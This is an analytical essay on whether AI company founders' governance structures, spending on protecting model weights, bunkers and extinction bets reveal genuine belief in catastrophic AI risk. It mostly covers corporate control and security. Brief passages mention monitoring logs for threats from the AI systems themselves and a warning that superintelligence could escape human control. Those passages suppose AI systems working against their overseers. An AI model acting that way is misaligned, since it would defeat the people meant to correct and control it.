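An AI founder can have a similar reason to bind himself. While his company is small, he can foresee that it might one day be worth a trillion dollars, and that he might then want to release a model he would now hold back. If he fears catastrophe, he gains something by letting other people overrule him later. If he privately thinks the danger is imaginary, he gets only a reputation for caution in return for the power he gives up.

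How much power a founder gives up depends on whether his overseers could really stop him. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20 percent chance they will someday try to block a decision worth $100 billion to him. The structure costs him $18 billion on average if they would succeed nine times in ten, but only $1 billion if they would succeed one time in twenty. A good reputation could easily earn him more than $1 billion by making hiring and fundraising easier. A founder who didn't believe in the danger could therefore afford a weak structure, so adopting one reveals little about his beliefs.

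According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic employees told a longtime critic more than a dozen times that the company's 2023 safety framework "binds them to a mast". But Anthropic could rewrite the framework on its own, and it did so in February 2026.

### OpenAI's board

Altman, Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed money for chips, so it created a company that could take investment but remained under the nonprofit board's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The board's duty was to humanity, and a simple majority could dismiss the chief executive. Altman told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important.

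Five months later, on 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Neither he nor the investors had any legal power to reverse the decision, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

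The crisis did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI found that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

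Altman's reaction is better evidence of his beliefs than his earlier praise for the board's power. A restraint is useful only if it holds when the person under it disagrees, and Altman negotiated for his return and for changes to the board. He may have thought the directors were making a terrible mistake, and the employees made their own threat. Suppose 60 percent of leaders who feared catastrophe enough to want a check on themselves would have fought to come back, and 90 percent of other leaders would have. An observer who started out 50 percent confident that Altman wanted such a check would drop to 40 percent.

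In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Under the deal that closed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The deal also removed the limits on investors' profits.

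The deal also strengthened the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to hold back a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI made these commitments to the two attorneys general, which gives outside officials a basis for enforcing them that no other lab's structure offers. But when the deal closed, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

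Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment research, joined the board and the committee on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post. Axios reported that he wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". A company that wanted a docile committee probably wouldn't have chosen him, but OpenAI also gained a respected critic in a week when it badly needed one. The committee's hardest test would be to block a release that Altman wanted. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that month doesn't seem to have been such a test, since OpenAI's head of safety systems defended the decision.

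### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Amodei and his co-founders set up Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In general, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023, was a more serious restraint. Its trustees hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), and they choose their own successors. They can elect and remove some of the company's directors, originally one and eventually a majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no say in day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company to wait, but only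 the directors could order a delay.

For three years outsiders couldn't judge how strong Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. A Wall Street Journal article carried in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque on 22 October 2026. The trust agreement became public four days later as an exhibit to Anthropic's share filing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

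The trust had also made little use of its power. Its appointees seem to have held an actual majority for only a few weeks in spring 2026, before one of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter at that time, Amodei could usually break a tie, so the trust's failure to fill the seat gave him the deciding vote for about five months.

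Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
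| T (one share) | The trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The trust chooses four directors, and the co-founders choose the other three through the general vote. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to cast the F share's votes. If the co-founders can't reach a majority, the share follows the public's vote. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders at the company.

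The share held by Anthropic's trust has no end date, but shareholders can amend the trust's powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the co-founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic's employees would therefore have a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back.

This makes the trust's strength depend on what Anthropic's employees believe. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most concerned about AI risk, they might side with the trustees against Amodei. But they might instead side with Amodei, who made them rich, as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive. Rijo reports that employees lose their voting shares if they go to work for a rival, so they couldn't move to a competitor in protest and still vote.

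Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be hard to intimidate, but they would probably have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

### DeepMind's failed bid and xAI's short-lived status

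When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google kept the board's membership secret, and it seems to have met only once. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

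Hassabis stayed, and in 2023 he took charge of the unit Google formed by merging DeepMind with its other main AI team. When Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, he co-wrote the post explaining the change. A leader might have done all this because he thought he could do more good inside Google than outside it, or because he had stopped caring about the original conditions.

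The years of negotiation are fair evidence that DeepMind's founders worried about who would control AI. They are weaker evidence that the founders wanted to restrain themselves, because independence would have shifted power from Google to the founders.

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk had sued OpenAI a few months before May 2024, accusing it of abandoning its public mission. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk has about 42 percent of the financial rights and more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

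Nobody seems to have tested xAI's public duty while it lasted. Because Musk controlled the company and outsiders couldn't enforce the duty, adopting it hardly restricted him and is poor evidence that he feared AI. Dropping it is slightly better evidence about his attitude to restraint, since he gave up even a duty this weak.

### Binding yourself or binding your investors

Elster later had doubts about applying the Ulysses story to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he discussed the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Similarly, AI company structures meant to restrain founders may really restrain investors. Founders who raise billions of dollars normally lose control to their investors, and a trust that fills the board with independent directors takes seats that investors would otherwise have won.

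Anthropic's F share is a restraint on investors. In June, Gioino (2026) described Anthropic's plan to go public in *Harvard Law* as the sale of a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto". The F share removes most of that danger by giving the veto to the co-founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites people familiar with the plan who said the F share would help protect the co-founders from shareholder pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the seven co-founders had split their holdings evenly, so each had only a modest stake.

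*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder has about 240 million shares and that 847 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. The seven co-founders therefore own about 10 percent of Anthropic, but they control 50.1 percent of the general vote. Their share of the vote is about five times their share of ownership, compared with about two times for Musk at SpaceX. However, a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and SpaceX has no such trust.

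Founders with no particular fear of AI also want extra votes. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A founder who thinks AI is harmless is therefore about as likely to set up the F share as one who thinks it might kill everyone.

The trust is harder to explain as a way of keeping control. If the co-founders had cared only about control, they could have taken the F share and tried to abolish the trust, which would have given them Zuckerberg's position at Meta. Instead they went public with a board on which outsiders can choose four of the seven members. Abolishing the trust just before the share sale would have embarrassed them, so its survival is only moderate evidence that they want a check on themselves. Their decision to create it in 2023 is somewhat better evidence, because they had less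 to lose then by not having one.

A company might also adopt such a structure to attract staff. TIME reported that Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, complaining as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Researchers like him are scarce and valuable, so even a founder who didn't share their fears would want to hire them. But they know the companies from the inside and can leave, so a structure probably has to actually restrain the founder to keep them for long.

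Each of Anthropic's co-founders has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At that price, each co-founder's stake is worth about $21 billion, so each would give away about $17 billion and keep about $4 billion. If they honor the pledge, it is strong evidence against the theory that they talk about catastrophe to get rich.

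A founder's decision to give away his money is weak evidence of how large a risk he believes in. A generous person might give away the same amount whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent or at 0.1 percent. If he thought there was a 25 percent chance of extinction, in which case the money would be worthless to him, giving it away would feel like about a quarter less of a sacrifice. An observer couldn't detect so small a difference from a gift this large.

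The pledge also doesn't require the co-founders to give up power. After giving away four fifths of their shares, they would own about 2 percent of Anthropic but still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities can't revoke, Rijo reports. This arrangement would suit both someone who wanted to steer AI safely and didn't care about money and someone who just wanted to be in charge.

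### Why founders loosen the knots

Each of the four companies now either has fewer restraints on its leaders than its founders once adopted or asked for, or has added ways around those restraints. A founder might loosen a restraint because investors demand it, because he has come to think AI is less dangerous, or because he could now gain more money and power without it.

If investor pressure explains why a company loosened its restraints, there should be a contract with terms and a deadline, and the founder should concede no more than it requires. OpenAI's case partly fits. In 2025 a group led by SoftBank could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, which is a good explanation for why OpenAI removed its limits on profit. But the investors paid in full even though the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI's earlier proposal to end that control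 therefore went further than was necessary to get their money, though OpenAI may have misjudged what they would accept.

A founder who now believes the danger is smaller should also state lower risk figures, be able to say what he learned, and relax precautions that investors ignore. Altman's public language did become milder between 2023 and 2025, so a change of belief could be part of the explanation at OpenAI. That explanation doesn't fit Musk, who gave his figure of 10 to 20 percent several months after xAI dropped its benefit status. According to CNBC's report, xAI dropped that status in the same month it closed a $6 billion funding round, so investors may have asked for the change, but no public contract shows that they did.

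A founder who removes a restraint for money or power keeps the same stated beliefs and removes it around the time it would start to hurt his interests. Anthropic's F share fits this pattern in some ways. Amodei's estimate of the risk has not fallen, outside investors had nothing to gain from losing their votes, and the co-founders asked for the share just before the public could buy in. But a founder who sincerely feared pressure from shareholders would also have asked for it then.

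The terms that limit the co-founders help distinguish these two motives. People who wanted power for its own sake would have had little reason to let the F share lapse when they leave, and could have tried to pass it on to chosen successors. Once it lapses, the trust would still choose most of the board, and the co-founders would have no special vote to overrule it. Until then, the most revealing event would be if the trust's directors tried to hold back a model that Amodei wanted to release. He could accept their decision or ask his employees to help him change the trust.

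## Spending on protecting model weights

A board or a trust can stop a chief executive from releasing a model, but not a thief who has already copied it. Whoever copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the owner's filters or monitoring. Running it is also cheap. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that a thief could produce 750 words with a similar model for less than a cent.

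A leader who thinks a model could kill millions of people should guard it like a weapon. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon look like "weaponizable nuclear materials". But theft also hurts profits, so any sensible company protects its weights. Security is evidence that a leader fears for the public only when it goes beyond what the business needs.

### What profit alone would pay for

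Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to its owner, and theft would destroy all of that value. A security program that cuts the chance of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent would save the owner $500 million on average, so a leader who cares only about profit would pay up to that much for it.

Now suppose a thief with the model would have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the theft does $100 billion of expected harm to the public, ten times the owner's own loss. Counting both losses, the program is worth 5 percent of $110 billion, or $5.5 billion.

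If the leader pays $2 billion for the program, he must think a theft would cost at least $40 billion in total, which is $30 billion more than his company would lose. If a life is valued at $10 million, that extra $30 billion implies he sees at least a 0.3 percent chance that a stolen model would kill a million people. Spending of this kind would therefore set a lower limit on the risk he believes in, whereas his decision to build AI sets only an upper limit.

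Low spending is harder to interpret, as it is with safety research. A leader who stops at $500 million may also expect the thief to get a similar model within months anyway, so a theft would bring the danger forward only a little.

The commercial benchmark also rises with the value of the model. If the model were worth $100 billion to its owner, profit alone would justify spending $5 billion, and we could infer nothing about executives' risk beliefs from a payment of $2 billion. Now that investors value labs at a trillion dollars or more, self-interest can explain very large security budgets.

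The kind of protection a company chooses may therefore be better evidence of its executives' beliefs about risk than the amount it spends. A company worried about profit mainly fears thieves who would compete with it. Defenses against terrorists are harder to explain by profit, because a terrorist who stole the model would not take customers away, though his victims might sue the company. Limits on what the chief executive can do with the weights are even harder to explain that way.

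### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it broadly requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice across the whole company, weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
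| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

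RAND did not grade individual labs. Its researchers wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", that it would probably require help from national security agencies, and that some of the work might take years. They also warned that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would need much more investment than the labs seemed likely to make. The experts agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would stop a top state agency determined to get the weights.

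No lab could have reached SL5 in 2024, so a leader's failure to reach it is not evidence of what he believed. Some labs may have missed much easier targets. In *Security*, a talk given after RAND's report, Lisa Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. Keeping weights there falls short of SL2. But even a leader who cared only about profit would have wanted those copies removed, so security this weak looks more like haste or carelessness than a considered view that the model is harmless.

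### What the labs have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends roughly SL4 security for every frontier developer whose models can either replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons or automate AI research. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends controls against malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO".

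Anthropic will not commit to these recommendations on its own. It unilaterally promises to maintain its existing protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3 (a separate scale from RAND's), and to run research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from employees and from the AI systems themselves. In April 2026, about two years after RAND's report, Anthropic reported that it had launched the research projects. That is rather late for a leader who expected very powerful AI within a few years.

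GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes Anthropic's reason for not committing alone, which is that it might fall behind its rivals. This reason is somewhat persuasive when the concern is theft by terrorists, because they could steal a rival's model instead.

The argument is weaker for theft by states. Amodei's reasons for building AI include keeping authoritarian states from getting it first, and a state that copied Anthropic's weights would catch up at once. The further Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, the more such a state gains by stealing Anthropic's weights instead of theirs. A leader who builds AI for this reason should therefore want better security than his rivals have, even if they refuse to improve theirs.

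Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also used RAND's scale. It recommended about SL2 for models that give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind said its security measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Hassabis's beliefs are especially hard to infer from security, because Google already needed strong defenses for its search and email businesses.

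OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify a RAND level. It required stronger security controls for "high" capability models and, for "critical" ones, a halt to development until the company had specified adequate security controls. This commitment is stricter than a recommendation to the industry, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as adequate.

Musk's company xAI published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, the same year he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 percent. Grok-1 was well behind the best models of the time, so he could have thought it harmless and still feared its successors.

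### The footnote Anthropic changed

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before using it for the first time. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, it amended a footnote about the attackers the standard didn't have to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

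Anthropic called this a minor revision. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it was, because they don't know how many employees have such access. But these are the employees best placed to steal the weights, and RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders.

Despite the narrower standard, Anthropic still planned for risks from its own staff. Its October 2024 plans included giving employees only temporary access to weights, with another employee's approval, and sweeping its offices for listening devices. Anthropic also says it adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. A company that wanted only an easy launch might have argued for keeping the older, weaker standard.

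Still, Anthropic made the test easier the week before announcing that it had passed. Suppose half of leaders who feared a catastrophic theft and three quarters of other leaders would have done this rather than delay the launch. An observer who was 50 percent confident that Anthropic's leader feared such a theft should then become 40 percent confident.

### Warnings and an alleged spy at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees were worried about security before ChatGPT came out in 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had told top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access sensitive information fairly easily. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of projects unrelated to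 their own work. Some of the employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, that the main code store doesn't contain the model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. So the complaints about the code store are mostly evidence about how OpenAI protected its other secrets.

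Those secrets are also commercially valuable, so if the employees were right, OpenAI was protecting itself less well than even a purely selfish company should have. Haste explains this better than a lack of concern for the public, which can't fully account for it. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that executives set aside security warnings from two employees in order to release models on time.

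In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to AsiaOne. That is a sacrifice for a company trying to move quickly, but it came a month after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had plenty of commercial and legal reasons to act.

The following month, on 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder that had been hidden in an executive conference room about two days earlier. The US Department of Justice describes the case in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

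Prosecutors have not charged the Saudi OpenAI employee with spying for a foreign state or accused him of stealing weights. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the government had not disclosed whether it thought he was acting alone. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he was free on bond by late November and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case.

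RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can reveal some of the techniques that improve AI systems. A recorder can pick up these ideas, though not model weights, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

The case reveals little about what Altman believes, since spies also target companies whose leaders fear nothing worse than lost sales. Finding the device within two days counts slightly in OpenAI's favor, because RAND's SL3 includes routine sweeps for unauthorized devices. The company's longer-term precautions are better evidence. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff, the group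 it had partly excluded from its standard in 2025. Meta bars most employees from the building that houses its superintelligence lab. Zuckerberg never signed the extinction statement, so a leader can evidently take this kind of precaution without fearing extinction.

### A delay for the sake of security

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run, announced in November, is more informative because Anthropic gave weight security as one of its two main reasons. Nobody can steal a model before it exists, and a leader who delays creating one until he can guard it is treating it more like a weapon than ordinary company property.

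Suppose the delay cost Anthropic $1 billion in sales and lowered the chance of theft by two percentage points. With the figures from the first example, the delay would save the company $200 million and the public another $2 billion. A leader who considered only profit would refuse the delay, while one who counted the public's loss would accept it. But if the model were worth $100 billion to Anthropic, the delay would save the company $2 billion, more than it cost. Outsiders don't know the model's value or how much the delay improved security, so they can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

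### Years of work, state help and secrecy

A leader who wants the strongest protection can't simply buy it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since used IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to call for a national program to reach the top level. The first draft of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Amodei has asked for laws requiring strong security for weights, and for companies to work with the government against major attackers. These requests are weak evidence of his beliefs about risk, because the same rules would bind his competitors and the state would bear some of the cost of protecting his property.

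The need for state help explains why no lab has SL5, but it is a weaker excuse for lacking SL3, which RAND's researchers didn't think was beyond a company's own means.

Strong security also slows research. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expected SL4 to reduce convenience and productivity much more than lower security levels do. A leader who thinks his lab must stay ahead to keep the world safe could reasonably refuse some of these measures. He would have less reason to refuse the software RAND recommends for letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it, because it protects the weights while slowing research less.

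Outsiders can see little of what labs spend on security. Thiergart said that the labs' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", and a lab that described its defenses in detail would help attackers. Weak public evidence is therefore a poor sign that a lab's security is weak, and visible measures such as turnstiles and former spies may do more to impress visitors than to deter a state. But a lab could let independent experts inspect its defenses and publish only the RAND level they found. A leader who had paid for SL4 would reveal very little by agreeing to this.

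## Bunkers, money and careers

Boards, investors and staff influence most of what a lab does, but a chief executive can buy land, take out a loan or change jobs without asking any of them. These private choices should therefore reflect the executive's own beliefs more directly. Journalists have paid most attention to bunkers. Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, writes that many tech leaders who worry publicly about AI are "putting their money where their mouths very often are".

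### What they have bought, and what they fear

Most of the evidence about Altman's preparations comes from Altman. In 2016 he told The New Yorker about three disasters that came up when his friends got drunk: a lethal engineered virus, an AI that attacks people, and nuclear war over scarce resources. He said he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". SFist (2016) quotes the passage and his backup plan for a pandemic, which was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

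AI was one of the three threats, but the supplies suit the other two. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and antibiotics treat infections. Altman also played down his friends' fears, telling Business Insider by email that most of them didn't expect the world to end and saw only "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for".

His later remarks are similar. Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again’* reports that he told the comedian Theo Von on his podcast that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker. The threat he mentioned was people dropping bombs again. In October 2026 he confirmed to Vanity Fair that his ranch can run without outside utilities. He admitted to a survivalist outlook, which he attributed partly to Covid-19, but denied owning a bunker with guns on the walls. *Конец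 света по подписке. Бесплатная версия доступна всем, премиальная — миллиардерам* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes the interview.

Ilya Sutskever only talked about building a bunker. In 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told his team "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", and added that using it would be optional. The story comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 90 current and former employees. Two more of her sources said he often mentioned a bunker, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. OpenAI and Sutskever did not reply when Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) asked them about it for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*.

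Sutskever's reason was that governments would want the technology badly enough to endanger the people who made it. So the remark is evidence that he expected AI to become extremely powerful, and much weaker evidence that he expected it to act against people. He was talking to colleagues rather than customers, so marketing is an unlikely motive.

Mark Zuckerberg has built more than the other executives, including an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet at his compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The shelter has an escape hatch and what appears to be a blast-resistant door, and Fortune (2024) put the cost of the whole compound at roughly $270 million. He has also admitted less than the others. Fortune reported that when Emily Chang asked him whether the shelter was a doomsday bunker, he named no threat and said, "It's like a basement."

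Thiel doesn't run a frontier lab, but he comes up in most articles on the subject. He became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 and owns property there. In 2022 local authorities refused him permission for a lodge built partly into a hillside, and in 2026 he bought a mansion in Buenos Aires, Antipov reports. Dupré writes that Thiel intends to flee to New Zealand if society collapses, which could happen for many reasons. Antipov found no confirmation that Musk created Starbase, the SpaceX company town in Texas, as a refuge.

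Stories about Anthropic's staff have become exaggerated as outlets repeat them. The headline of the Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) says tech workers are buying bunkers, but the article, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says some Anthropic employees are looking at remote properties. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), which also relays the Journal, describes serious discussions in the company's early days about buying land as a refuge from an AI catastrophe, and stresses that these were discussions, not a purchase. Unlike Altman's gas masks, this plan was a response to AI, but neither account names an executive who took part.

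### Why shelters are weak evidence

A $10 million shelter costs 0.1 percent of a $10 billion fortune. If the owner would give up the whole fortune to save his life, the shelter is worth buying if it has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving him. If he could recover 80 percent of the price by selling the land, the net cost is $2 million, and a 1 in 5,000 chance is enough. That chance covers all the disasters he foresees, so the risk of plagues and nuclear war could justify the purchase even for someone who had never heard of AI.

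Many rich people who don't run AI labs have hideaways too. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told The New Yorker he guessed that "fifty-plus per cent" of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of hideaway (Osnos, 2017). He compared the decision to buying a vacation home. The fear he had heard about most was that people who lost their jobs to AI might turn on the wealthy.

The same article described preparations from Silicon Valley to Wall Street, according to SFist (2017). Fox News reported that the head of an investment firm told Osnos he kept a helicopter fueled at all times. Quartz lists the chief executive of Reddit, who had laser eye surgery because glasses might be hard to find after a collapse, and a venture capitalist who took up archery.

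Hoffman's guess can serve as a rough base rate. If 50 percent of billionaires who don't fear an AI catastrophe have a refuge, and 55 percent of those who fear one do, then learning that a leader has a refuge should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that he fears a catastrophe only from 50 to 52 percent.

A bunker would presumably not protect anyone from a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, so a leader who feared that would have less reason to build one than a leader who feared a pandemic. Altman has joked that a bunker won't matter in an AI apocalypse, according to Business Insider. Bunkers make more sense for disasters that some people could survive. Foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX once discussed buying the island nation of Nauru for bunkers, in case of an event that killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of humanity, The Korea Daily reports,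 but they never went ahead.

Antipov reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers have been rehearsing what they would do after a major AI incident, including cyberattacks that could paralyze banks, cut off the internet and disrupt power and water supplies. A ranch with its own power and water would be very useful in a lesser disaster like this, so Altman's ranch is consistent with a fear of AI-driven chaos, though he gives Covid as his reason for having it.

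### Betting on the end of the world

A bet on extinction should be better evidence of belief than a shelter, which people may buy for other reasons, such as the view. But someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. *Betting on bad futures*, a forum post, explains a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist up front, so the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted extinction. If the world still exists on the agreed date, the pessimist pays back a larger sum.

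The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about uncontrollable AI since the 2000s. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ended the world before 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030.

It's tempting to conclude that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 50 percent or more. But he got his money about 13 years early, and most people would rather have money sooner. If p is the chance of doom and d is the rate at which he discounts money for each year of waiting, he breaks even when

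(1 − p) × 200 / (1 + d)^13 = 100.

| Yearly discount | Chance of doom at which he breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone who simply wanted money sooner could therefore take Yudkowsky's side of the bet without expecting the world to end. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, since at that rate he could double his $100 by 2030 without the bet. In a comment below the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would also free borrowers from repaying a mortgage.

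Yudkowsky replied that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and he hoped to use Caplan's winning streak to help humanity survive. This was mostly a joke, but it means that Yudkowsky, who took the pessimistic side of one of the best-known bets on human extinction, didn't intend it as a careful estimate.

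Another commenter described an older bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky would expect to gain only if he put the chance of that outcome below 1 percent. The bet has no deadline, but a low estimate could mean either that he expected such an AI to kill everyone or that he doubted anyone would build it.

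Few others have made such a bet. Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colburn did, despite Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples".

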